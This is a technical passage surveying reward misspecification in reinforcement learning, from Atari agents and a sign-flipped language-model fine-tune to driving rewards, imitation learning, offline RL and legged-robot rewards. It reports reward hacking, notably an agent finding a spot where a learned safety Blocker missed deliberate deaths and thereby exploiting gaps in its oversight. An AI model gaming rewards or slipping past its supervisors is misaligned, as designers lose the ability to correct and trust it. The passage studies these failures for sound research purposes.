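The first Blocker worked well until about 16 million frames into training. The agent then learned a new way to die, by running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting for the coyote. The Blocker presumably failed to detect the danger because this position looked unlike its training examples. The agent was penalised only when the Blocker intervened, so each death the Blocker missed gave the agent the exploit's extra reward without a penalty. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without supervision.

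Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels and trained it again:

| Supervision | Deaths per frame |
|---|---|
| None | 0.005 |
| First Blocker, average | 0.002 |
| Corrected Blocker | 0.0001 |

The correction made deaths 50 times rarer than with no supervision, but a well-timed death still raised the score, so random exploration could turn any gap in the Blocker into a new exploit. Setting the "done" flag at each lost life would remove the incentive to die. Saunders and colleagues used this setting for their Space Invaders agent, with the game continuing after each death, but they don't describe it as a remedy for the Road Runner exploit.

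### The end-of-episode signal and curiosity

Stopping the return at death can also teach an agent to survive, even if its rewards have nothing to do with the game.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, when they trained agents without any game score. The agents learned to predict what they would see next and received a reward equal to their prediction error, so surprising events earned more reward than familiar ones. The study covered 54 environments, including 48 Atari games.

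A curiosity reward based on this kind of prediction error is never negative, so it also acts as a survival bonus if the return stops at death. In Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in the air to knock out bricks, a reward of 1 for each step alive and 0 on death is enough to produce a high score. An experimenter could therefore mistake the effect of the "done" flag for successful curiosity.

Burda and colleagues therefore removed the end-of-episode flag. The return then included rewards collected after a death, and dying became an ordinary transition from the last scene of one game to the first scene of the next. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because they had seen the beginning of the game most often and could predict it best.

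In the restart condition, P is zero and V(start) is usually lower than V(here). In Breakout, for example, the remaining bricks form more complicated patterns as the agent hits more of them, and these patterns are harder to predict. When the agent runs out of lives, the bricks return to the uniform rows that it has already seen many times.

An agent that collects game points can keep earning reward by restarting, because the points are worth the same each time. Restarting soon stops rewarding a curiosity-driven agent, because its reward shrinks as it sees the same states again.

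Curiosity often led to good play. The agents scored higher than random players in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how they processed images. In some games they did worse than random play, because what was hard to predict had little to do with the score.

In the random network distillation study, Burda and colleagues combined the two kinds of return. They let the curiosity return run on after "game over" but stopped the return from game points there. Because returns are sums, they could train one value estimate for each and add them:

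$$V = V_{\text{points}} + V_{\text{curiosity}}$$

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" gives the example of a player considering a difficult jump to reach a suspected secret room. The jump will probably end the game, but the player would lose only the time it takes to replay the familiar opening. If the return stops when the game ends, the player appears to lose every future discovery and may never try the jump.

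In Montezuma's Revenge, agents driven only by curiosity explored more rooms when the return continued after death. The same was true of agents that also received game points, though the difference was smaller and average scores were similar whether or not the return continued. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that a continuing return helps exploration than that it raises scores.

### Rewards with the wrong sign

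An agent can also seek out what its designers meant to punish because a programming error has turned the penalty into a reward.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes such an error. The researchers asked people to choose the most positive and happy of four possible continuations of a passage from a book. They trained a reward model to predict these choices, then used reinforcement learning to make a language model produce text with a high predicted reward. To keep the text natural, they subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original language model. For a passage x and a continuation y, the quantity to maximise was

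$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

where r is the predicted reward, π is the model in training, ρ is the original model and β sets the size of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from ρ.

While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, because the model would also be rewarded for moving away from natural language. But the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the two reversals evidently cancelled out for that term. The model still wrote fluent text while maximising −r.

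With the correct signs, the optimal policy gives each continuation a probability proportional to $\rho\, e^{r/\beta}$. The bug changes this to $\rho\, e^{-r/\beta}$, which reverses the effect of the reward. Suppose β is 0.5 and the original model is equally likely to write a cheerful continuation with r = 1 and a gloomy one with r = −1. The cheerful continuation should become about 55 times as likely as the gloomy one, but the bug makes the gloomy one about 55 times as likely as the cheerful one.

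The instructions had told people to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its tone was positive. The model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening passage was. Reversing the sign turns the largest penalty into the largest reward. If explicit text has r = −5 in the example above, the bug makes it about 3,000 times as likely as the gloomy text.

More exploration or longer training would only have brought the model closer to this result. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem after training had finished. They suggest giving everyone who rates the text a way to stop training, like the cord workers can pull to halt a Toyota production line.

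Sign errors can also affect only some of the data, because people who compare two answers sometimes mark the worse one as better. *RLTHF* (2025) describes an experiment with two public datasets in which the researchers trained a reward model on the original labels, then reversed every label that didn't match the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in one dataset and 20% in the other. Language models trained on the revised labels improved more than those trained on the originals, which suggests that the changes corrected more mistakes than they introduced.

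If people reverse a share q of the labels at random, the average difference between the better and the worse answer is multiplied by 1 − 2q. At 25%, the difference is half as large but keeps the right sign, which changes only when more than half of the labels are wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead models a chance of reversal that varies from one comparison to another. If errors cluster in one kind of question, more than half of the labels for that kind could be wrong even though most labels in the dataset are right.

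### Driving rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

Every term in a reward function can have the right sign and the total can still rank a disaster above a safe outcome. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed a simple test for this. The designer picks two courses of events, A and B, that almost everyone would rank the same way, and calculates the return of each. If people prefer B, the reward function should satisfy

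$$G(A) < G(B)$$

where G is the return for the whole drive. This requires no training, so a designer can do it before an agent has driven at all.

For A, Knox and colleagues used a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination. For B, they used a car that stays parked. They examined ten published reward functions in detail, often after asking the researchers for missing information, and could estimate both returns for nine. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. (One of these came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

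The reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of added speed. It subtracts 2 points if the car is entirely in the opposite lane, but only 0.00002 points for total collision damage. On a 1 km route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes halfway therefore gets 500 + 3 − 2 = 501 points, while a parked car gets none. Here are the returns for CARLA and five other reward functions:

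| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Reach the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Motorway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| City driving with a motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving among pedestrians | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

Only the last two put the crash below staying parked. (For the last one, Knox and colleagues print −515.71 for the crash, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Their later calculations match the corrected figure used here.)

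Reaching the destination has the highest return in every row, so an agent that can drive safely should do so rather than crash. The problem arises when it can't, because under the CARLA rewards, a car that is certain to crash halfway still gets a higher return by setting off than by staying parked.

The two reward functions that pass this test can still tolerate far too much risk. Knox and colleagues calculate the chance of success p at which driving and staying parked have equal expected returns:

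$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

For the intersection, p is 0.835, so the car should set off even if it crashes on 16% of its trips. Driving among pedestrians requires a success rate of 96%. Because the routes are short, these rates correspond to one collision per 0.11 km and per 1.02 km, respectively. Even the stricter threshold allows a crash rate about 2,000 times Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

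With CARLA's other rewards unchanged, the collision penalty would have to be about 2 million points before a car that crashes once every 2,000 km, still a poor safety record, scored no better than a parked one. A penalty that large could overwhelm the learning updates from ordinary driving, and an agent early in training would learn to stay parked.

Knox and colleagues respond to this last objection by arguing that the reward function should describe the real task, regardless of the agent's current skill. Designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin training with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves.

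Knox and colleagues suggest checking whether an agent has already learned an exploit by comparing the return of a recorded episode with that of the same episode, changed as little as possible to remove the unwanted behaviour. For Road Runner, the agent in the changed episode would survive and enter level 2 with its present skill.

Designers who tune a reward function by watching trained agents could easily miss that it ranks a crash above staying parked, because an agent that usually reaches its destination seldom faces a choice between staying parked and a likely crash. All eight research groups that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent drove satisfactorily.

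## Imitation and offline learning: when the sign of the reward does the work

A designer who can't write a good reward function for driving can record an expert driver and train an agent to imitate the recordings. Many imitation methods still use rewards, but calculate them from the recordings with a formula. Some formulas produce only positive rewards, which push the agent to prolong its episodes, and others produce only negative rewards, which push it to end them, regardless of what the expert did.

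### Turning a classifier into a reward

The simplest imitation method, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Small errors add up, and the agent can drift into situations that the recordings don't cover.

In adversarial imitation learning, the agent acts in the environment while a second network, the classifier, learns to tell its actions from the expert's. For each action, the classifier outputs D, the estimated probability that the action came from the expert. The agent's reward rises with D, so the agent learns to take actions that the classifier attributes to the expert. The classifier keeps training on the agent's latest behaviour. If the imitation becomes perfect, D is 0.5 for every action.

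Researchers commonly calculate the reward with one of three formulas:

| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three give higher rewards for more expert-like actions, but they differ in how those rewards compare with the zero reward that follows the end of an episode. As Kostrikov and colleagues point out, −log(1 − D) is never negative, so it encourages the agent to stay in the episode even when its actions look nothing like the expert's. Because log D is never positive, it encourages the agent to end the episode.

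AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) uses the mixed formula in the last column, which can have either sign. Early in training, the classifier easily recognises the agent's clumsy actions, so most rewards are negative. If D is 0.1 on every step and γ is 0.99, a 100-step episode has a return of −139, while a 5-step episode has a return of −11. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly learn to end episodes early instead of imitating the expert. A skilled imitator would not have this reason to quit, but a beginner can get caught in the same quitting loop as the wolf.

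### A loop that beats the expert

Kostrikov and colleagues use a three-state task to show how −log(1 − D) can fail. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. The agent takes the same route but goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before reaching the goal.

The best possible classifier compares how often the expert and the agent make each move:

- Moving from state 1 to state 2 makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the agent's, so D is 1/2 and the reward is 0.693.
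- Moving to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.099.
- The expert never goes back, so D is 0 for that move and the reward is 0.

At γ = 0.99, the returns are

$$\text{expert: } 0.693 + 0.99 \times 1.099 = 1.78$$

$$\text{agent: } 0.693 + 0 + 0.99^2 \times 0.693 + 0.99^3 \times 1.099 = 2.44$$

The detour delays the final reward slightly but lets the agent collect the 0.693 twice. For the expert's path to have the higher return, the reward for the first move would have to be less than about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal. Here it is 63%. (The paper prints the two rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-ten logarithms. Changing the base multiplies every reward by the same constant, so the comparison comes out the same.)

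Further training of the classifier wouldn't easily fix this. Suppose the agent goes back and forth forever. Half of its moves are still from state 1 to state 2, so D stays at 1/2 and the agent collects 0.693 on every second step. From state 2, this loop is worth 34.5. Reaching the goal would be better only if its reward exceeded 34.5, which requires a classifier so certain that 1 − D is about $10^{-15}$. In practice, programmers cap the reward well below 34.5 to keep training stable.

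Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, work out when looping pays in general. They assume a perfect classifier that gives a reward of R whenever the agent does what the expert would do and zero otherwise. One step from the goal, the agent can finish and collect R once. It can also alternate between a wrong action and a right one, which brings $\gamma R + \gamma^3 R + \dots$, or $\gamma R/(1-\gamma^2)$. Looping is at least as good when

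$$\gamma^2 + \gamma \ge 1$$

which is true for any γ above 0.618. Almost all practical tasks use a higher discount factor than that.

### Good scores without any demonstrations

Kostrikov and colleagues tested whether an agent could do well with only a positive reward and no expert data on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls. They used the reward −log(1 − D) with an untrained classifier whose output D was always 0.5, so the agent received 0.693 on every step whatever it did. The agent scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and outperformed behavioural cloning.

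Hopper's own scoring gives 1 point for each step the robot stays up, plus points for speed. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a robot that stood still throughout would score about 1,000. The comparison also put cloning at a disadvantage, because the recordings included only every 20th step. Kostrikov and colleagues note that cloning is competitive when it has the full recordings.

The same formula, −log(1 − D), failed on tasks that the expert aimed to finish quickly. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset demonstrated two such tasks for a simulated robot arm: reaching a block and pushing one block next to another. An agent trained with this formula completely failed to imitate the demonstrations, even with 600 of them.

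A high score on a single task therefore doesn't show that an algorithm has learned from the expert. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for imitation and reward learning, includes a pair that isolates the effect of the reward's sign. In both tasks, the agent can alternate between two states for ten steps or leave early through a third. Every step earns a reward of +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−. The best policy is to stay for all ten steps in EarlyTerm+ and to leave after two in EarlyTerm−. An algorithm that learns from the expert should pass both tasks.

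Freire and colleagues tested three public implementations of GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), the best-known adversarial method, with 15 random seeds each. None of them passed both tasks:

| Implementation | EarlyTerm+ | EarlyTerm− |
|---|---|---|
| imitation library | Expert level | Worse than random |
| Stable Baselines | Expert level | Worse than random |
| Justin Fu's inverse_rl | Worse than random | Expert level |

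A researcher who compared these implementations only on Hopper could mistakenly conclude that some imitate better than others, when the difference is whether they reward the agent for surviving.

The pair of tasks also exposed a flaw in a program that learns rewards from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. It matched the expert in some runs and did no better than random in others. All its clips had the same length and every step in a task earned the same reward, so no clip was better than another. The network that predicted rewards therefore kept its random starting values, which favoured staying or leaving by chance.

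### Learning a reward for the end of the episode

Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by using the classifier to set the absorbing state's reward, which is zero by convention. Their algorithm, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), adds an absorbing state to the end of every expert and agent episode. An extra input marks this state, and the classifier trains on it like any other.

In the three-state task, an agent that loops forever never enters the absorbing state, so the classifier associates that state with the expert and gives it a high reward. Even if D were only 0.5 there, the reward −log(1 − D) would be 0.693 on every step after the goal, for a discounted total of 68.6 at γ = 0.99, twice the return from looping.

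The remedy also removes the gain from falling. Suppose the expert never falls and the mixed formula gives a clumsy agent −2.20 per step. The absorbing state now appears only in the agent's episodes, so its reward is negative too, and the agent can't escape the penalties by ending the episode. If D is 0.1 both before and after a fall, the agent gets −2.20 per step either way.

DAC quickly learned both robot arm tasks, although the human demonstrations were noisy. Adding the total value of the absorbing state, $\gamma r_a/(1-\gamma)$, directly to the last reward is equivalent in theory, but it made training much less stable.

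### Several ways for an episode to end

An expert's episodes may all end in success, while the agent's can also end in failure. Jena and colleagues object that DAC uses the same absorbing state for both outcomes. If that state is worth 68.6, the agent receives 68.6 for stepping into lava as well as for reaching the goal. Only the last action differs, and its reward is small by comparison. They add that DAC requires changing the environment's code, which isn't always possible.

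They compared several rewards on five grid tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends it, but only the red door counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent has to open the red door and then the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red one is still closed. In DistShift, reaching the goal or entering lava ends the episode. The table shows how often each agent succeeded.

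| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D, untrained classifier | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| DAC | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With an untrained classifier, log D is a constant penalty of 0.693 per step. The agent solved Empty perfectly without any expert data because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalties. In GoToDoor, it went to the nearest door, which is red about a quarter of the time. The paper's text gives a success rate of 25% for this agent, but its table gives 38%. In RedBlueDoors, it never succeeded, presumably because opening the blue door is the quickest way to end the episode.

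Jena and colleagues call the mixed formula in the last row a neutral reward. Their argument for it again assumes a perfect classifier, which now gives R for the expert's action and −R for any other. One step from the goal, finishing brings R, while looping brings

$$-R + \gamma R - \gamma^2 R + \dots = -\frac{R}{1+\gamma}$$

This is always negative, so the agent never gains by looping. It doesn't gain by leaving through the wrong exit either, because the last action then brings −R instead of R.

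The evidence for neutral rewards is weaker than it appears in the table. Each figure comes from 60 test episodes, so neutral rewards beat log D in GoToDoor by about two episodes. Jena and colleagues also wrote their own version of DAC, which learns only from the agent's latest behaviour, while the original reuses older experience.

Kostrikov and colleagues blamed this same neutral reward for early exits. Both accounts can be right, because Jena and colleagues consider which policy is optimal once the classifier is perfect, while Kostrikov and colleagues describe what an agent learns early in training. An agent that can't yet do what the expert does gets −R on almost every step, so its best available policy is to end the episode. The expert's episodes in the grid tasks lasted only about ten steps, and an agent can learn to match them much sooner than it can learn to walk.

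Results from harder tasks support this reading. In *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, Wang and Li (2021) compared eight reward formulas on six simulated robots. The table shows the results for three of the formulas with one of the algorithms. A score of 1 is about expert level.

| Robot | Does a fall end the episode? | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
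|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Yes | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hopper | Yes | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d | Yes | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BipedalWalker | Yes | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Half-Cheetah | No | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | No | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

All three reward formulas work about equally well when the agent can't end the episode. When it can end the episode by falling, only −log(1 − D) reaches expert level. log D fails completely, and the neutral reward does little better.

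A positive sign isn't enough by itself. Wang and Li also tried $e^D$, which ranges from 1 to 2.72. It scored about 0 on Ant, 0.24 on Walker2d and 0.56 on Hopper. They suspect it gives too much reward to actions that look nothing like the expert's. By contrast, using D as the reward worked about as well as −log(1 − D).

A designer therefore has to know how episodes can end before choosing a reward formula. A positive reward suits tasks where episodes end only in failure, and a negative reward suits tasks where they end only in success. If episodes can end either way, the neutral reward has the best results so far, but only on small grids.

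### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline learning, the agent learns only from recordings of past behavior. The recordings include rewards, so the agent can in principle do better than whoever was recorded. Designers use this approach where trial and error would be dangerous or expensive.

Scarce data can mislead such an agent. Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 tries of one action, with an average reward of 0.6, and two lucky tries of another, with an average of 1. An agent that picks the action with the higher average chooses the second, based on only two tries. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains the usual solution, which is to compare cautious lower estimates instead. If the agent subtracts $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the average of n tries, the well-tested action scores 0.57 and the other 0.29.

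Researchers call this principle pessimism. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* contrasts it with the optimism that helps agents explore, since optimism leads an agent away from the existing data and pessimism keeps it there. In tasks with many steps, the algorithm subtracts a penalty from every value estimate. In a slightly simplified form of the formula in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the estimate is

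$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \hat V(s') - \Gamma(s,a)$$

where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward, $\hat V(s')$ is the average estimated value of the next state, and Γ grows as the data on action a in state s become scarcer. Γ acts like a step penalty for entering unfamiliar territory, and it is there whatever rewards the designer has chosen.

### Agents that learned from the wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that this hidden penalty can be enough to produce good behaviour. They replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. The table shows their results for the offline algorithm ATAC on recordings of a mediocre Hopper agent. A score of 100 is expert level.

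| Policy | Score | Average steps per episode (at most 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded agent | 44.3 | 457 |
| Behavioural cloning | 53.3 | 541 |
| ATAC, true rewards | 84.8 | 808 |
| ATAC, all rewards zero | 94.0 | 1,000 |
| ATAC, random rewards | 92.3 | 999 |
| ATAC, reversed rewards | 91.5 | 998 |

The agents trained on wrong rewards scored higher than the one trained on the true rewards and almost never fell, even though the reversed rewards effectively favored hopping slowly and falling soon.

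Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with how people collect data. A recording of Hopper stops when the robot falls, so the data contain nothing about what happens afterwards. Pessimism makes the agent avoid anything the data don't cover, including the aftermath of a fall. The longest recordings also tend to have the highest scores, because a robot that stays up longer covers more ground. An agent that learns to stay within the data as long as possible therefore ends up hopping well. Li and colleagues call the incentive to stay within the data a survival instinct, and the link between length and quality a length bias.

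Behavioural cloning copies actions that are common in the data, including common actions that led to a fall 50 steps later. When leaving the data is penalised, value estimation passes that penalty back to earlier steps, so an action that eventually leads out of the data gets a low value even if it is common.

The size of the penalty explains why reversed rewards don't make the robot throw itself down. In Li and colleagues' settings for ATAC, value estimates can drop to at least twice the discounted total of receiving the worst reward forever. If the worst reward is −1 and γ is 0.99, staying in the data can't be worth less than −100, while the estimate for leaving can drop as low as −200. Under the usual convention, a fall would be worth zero, so an agent with only negative rewards would fall as soon as it could.

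Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the constrained problem of maximising whatever rewards the data contain while staying within the data. The resulting policy is good if the rewards are right, or if every policy that stays within the data and does well on the wrong rewards also does well on the true ones.

They found a similar effect in 15 robot arm tasks. Recordings of failures stopped after 500 steps, and reaching the goal counted as entering a state where the arm could stay forever. With reversed rewards, long failures had higher recorded returns than quick successes. ATAC and a related algorithm, PSPI, still generally matched or outperformed behavioural cloning.

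### Where the effect stops

The effect disappears when length carries no information, as in Half-Cheetah, where every recording lasts 1,000 steps because the robot can't end an episode by falling. On recordings of a mediocre agent, an algorithm called CQL scored 57.2 with the true rewards, 43.2 with every reward set to zero and 42.7 with reversed rewards. Most Half-Cheetah agents trained on wrong rewards did, at best, about as well as the agent in the recordings.

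It also weakens when the data contain many different ways to survive. On a Hopper dataset that mixes recordings from the whole course of an agent's training, ATAC scored 101.5 with true rewards and 48.1 with reversed ones. PSPI with reversed rewards scored 31.0, about the score for standing still, although its robot stayed up for all 1,000 steps of every episode. The constrained problem implies this result, because if the rewards penalise speed and the data include a robot that stands still, the best policy within the data is not to move.

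More varied data usually help offline learning because they may contain better behaviour. But with poor rewards they can make the result worse, because the agent relies on those rewards to choose among the ways of surviving.

The algorithm matters too. Trained on recordings of a mediocre Walker2d agent, CQL scored 81.4 with the true rewards but no more than 14.5 with any of the wrong ones.

Two features of the experiments favoured the agents with wrong rewards. Li and colleagues removed the recorded moments of falling from the Hopper and Walker2d data before training the agents. Otherwise, an agent could have stayed within the data by falling. Removing these moments made little difference to ATAC and PSPI when they trained on the true rewards, but Li and colleagues don't report the same check for the wrong rewards. They also tried up to four settings of the algorithm for each dataset and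 type of reward and kept the one with the best true score, so some information about the true rewards reached agents that had never trained on them.

Li and colleagues suggest using the effect deliberately. If designers remove every unsafe step from a dataset, a pessimistic agent should avoid unsafe states without any explicit penalty. In a preliminary test, this approach did about as well as the best specialised algorithms on most of 16 simulated safety tasks. It failed on the four that involved moving in a circle, where the agents' safety violations were between two and six times the limit.

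The same mechanism can preserve unwanted behaviour. If the recordings reflect a social prejudice, a pessimistic agent may reproduce it, and Li and colleagues warn that relabelling the data with better rewards won't easily correct this. They recommend training offline algorithms on wrong rewards as a routine check. If the score barely drops, it depended mostly on the dataset rather than the rewards.

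## Robot control: survival bonuses, termination penalties and time limits

With a hand-written reward, no recordings keep a robot on its feet, so the designer has to make sure that falling never pays.

### A typical reward for walking

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to cross stairs, slopes and obstacles. They simulated 4,096 robots at once, which cut training to under 20 minutes. Each robot receives a commanded velocity, and its reward is the sum of nine terms:

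| What the term measures | Reward per second |
|---|---|
| Matching the commanded velocity | Up to 1 |
| Matching the commanded turning rate | Up to 0.5 |
| Moving up or down | −4 × speed² |
| Rolling and pitching | −0.05 × rate² |
| Joint speed and acceleration | −0.001 × (speed² + acceleration²) |
| Joint torque | −0.00002 × torque² |
| Changing the joints' target positions | −0.25 × rate² |
| Collisions of the knees or shanks | −0.001 each |
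| Long steps | 2 × (seconds a foot spends in the air − 0.5) |

An episode ends when the robot's body touches something, which counts as a crash, or after 20 seconds.

The two tracking terms together add at most 1.5 per second, and they shrink quickly as the error grows. The first equals $e^{-\text{error}^2/0.25}$, so a robot that stands still when told to walk at 1 m/s gets only 0.02 per second from it. The penalties have no limit, and most grow with the square of the movement. If an untrained robot's body bounces at 0.6 m/s, the penalty for vertical movement alone is 1.44 per second, almost as much as perfect tracking would add. An untrained, flailing robot therefore gets a negative total reward on most steps, and a crash stops these losses by ending the episode.

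Newer designs follow the same pattern. *FT-WBC* (2026), which trains a legged robot to walk and handle objects, keeps the tracking weights of 1 and 0.5 and adds penalties for body oscillation, collisions and slipping feet. Some penalties apply only past a threshold. In *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*, from the widely used robot-training toolkit Isaac Lab, the joint-limit penalty is zero until a joint crosses its soft limit, then grows with the distance beyond it.

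### How large a terminal penalty has to be

The threshold for the robot beside the stairwell applies here too. If a robot expects a reward of −c on every future step, a terminal penalty deters falling only if it is larger than c/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 and an expected −0.5 per step, staying up has an expected return of −50, so the robot does better by ending the episode in any way that carries a penalty below 50. The threshold would be 10 at γ = 0.95 and 500 at γ = 0.999.

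The required penalty shrinks as the robot improves. Once the robot earns an average of 0.02 per step, staying up is worth 2, so falling loses 2 even without a terminal penalty. The penalty therefore has to be largest at the start of training, when falls are most common and a large penalty disturbs the value estimates most.

With Rudin and colleagues' reward weights, the penalty needed to deter falling can be more than twice the value of perfect tracking. The policy acts 50 times per second, so perfect tracking earns 0.03 per step, or a discounted total of 3 at γ = 0.99. A policy early in training that loses 3 points per second loses 0.06 per step, or a discounted total of 6, so only a penalty above 6 would deter it from falling. Their nine reward terms include no penalty for falling.

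Other designers include a termination penalty. *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts 10 when contact of the arms, body or head ends the episode, alongside tracking weights of 2 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a one-time penalty of 10 equals a loss of 0.1 per step continued indefinitely. A policy that expects to lose more than that would do better by terminating, so the tracking rewards have to make up for most of the other penalties. *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025) uses a separate term to penalise premature termination.

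Choosing the size of a fall penalty can be harder in navigation tasks. The robot in *Resilient Legged Local Navigation* (2023) receives a fixed penalty for falling and another penalty on every time step until it is close to its target. The per-step penalties add up as the target gets farther away, so a fall penalty that is large enough for short walks may be too small for long ones.

### Survival bonuses and standing still

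A survival bonus prevents deliberate falls if it exceeds the expected loss per step. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.5 per step ranks policies the same way as a terminal penalty of 50. Both reward the robot for staying up, whether or not it goes anywhere.

Gym, a standard collection of test tasks, gives its one-legged Hopper a bonus of 1 per step plus its forward speed in metres per second. Its Humanoid gets 5 per step plus 1.25 times its speed. Suppose the robot can stand still without ever falling, or move and fall with probability h on each step. If the bonus is b and moving adds v per step, moving has the higher return when

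$$h < \frac{(1-\gamma)\,v}{\gamma\, b}$$

The table gives the result for a speed of 1 m/s, leaving out the small penalties for effort.

| Robot | Moving is better at γ = 0.99 if falls are rarer than | At γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | One in 99 steps | One in 999 steps |
| Humanoid | One in 396 steps | One in 3,996 steps |

An inexperienced robot falls much more often than this, so it can easily learn to stand still before it learns to walk safely. A higher discount factor makes the problem worse because it gives more weight to the future bonuses the robot would lose by falling.

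In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) found that a Hopper robot trained using PPO without discounting learned to stay in place and collect the survival bonus. The bonus was only part of the cause, because the algorithm also mishandled the time limit, which made training unstable.

The Humanoid task in the simulator Isaac Gym has a similar weakness. Its reward code, printed in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025), gives separate rewards for survival, an upright body and the right heading, so a robot that stands facing its target can collect all three without taking a step.

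Survival bonuses are still common, but their sizes vary widely. *SignBot* (2025), which teaches a humanoid sign language, uses a weight of 1, and *GeCCo* (2025), which trains legged robots to walk and move objects by making a sequence of contacts, uses 10. These weights are hard to interpret without the other reward terms. GeCCo also ends the episode if the robot makes no progress through its contacts for 8 seconds, so the robot can't collect the bonus indefinitely by standing still. This time limit discourages standing still only if the expected future rewards are positive. If they are negative, standing still for 8 seconds would be a safe way to end the episode.

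*Agile But Safe* (2024) instead penalises a robot for standing still away from its goal while facing the wrong way. Another common remedy is to reward the robot for getting closer to a target position. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) couldn't use this reward because its robot doesn't track its global position. With only an exponential reward for following the commanded velocity, the robot moved too cautiously to ever cross the obstacles.

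### Clipping the total at zero

A designer can also remove the incentive to fall by setting the total reward for a step to zero whenever it is negative. Rudin and colleagues' published code, legged_gym, has this option. The documentation for LeggedGym-Ex, a toolkit based on that code, explains in *Developing Custom Reward Functions* that the program makes this change after adding up all the weighted terms for the step. The option is on by default, according to LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config*.

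If negative step totals are clipped to zero, no step is worth less than the zero that follows a fall. The robot can't gain by falling, and the designer doesn't have to estimate how much reward an untrained robot will lose. However, a robot that improves its total from −10 to −0.1 receives no more reward, because both totals become zero. If every action leads to a negative total, the robot has no reason to prefer standing to falling, and it learns nothing until it happens to produce a step with a positive total.

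Clipping can also make a rough gait score higher than a smooth one. Suppose the rough gait alternates between +1 and −1, while the smooth one earns 0.3 on every step. Over two steps they earn 0 and 0.6. After clipping they earn 1 and 0.6, because the rough gait's −1 becomes 0. With Rudin and colleagues' weights, even a violent jolt on one step can lose the robot no more than the positive reward it would have earned on that step.

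*Shape Your Body* (2026) lists two survival rewards of 0.05, one labelled "clipped" and the other "unclipped". If the labels mean that the second is added after clipping, a robot gets at least 0.05 for every step it survives, however large its penalties. At γ = 0.99, staying up indefinitely would then be worth at least 5 more than falling, but all states with penalties large enough to be clipped would still give the same reward.

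### Raising penalties as the robot improves

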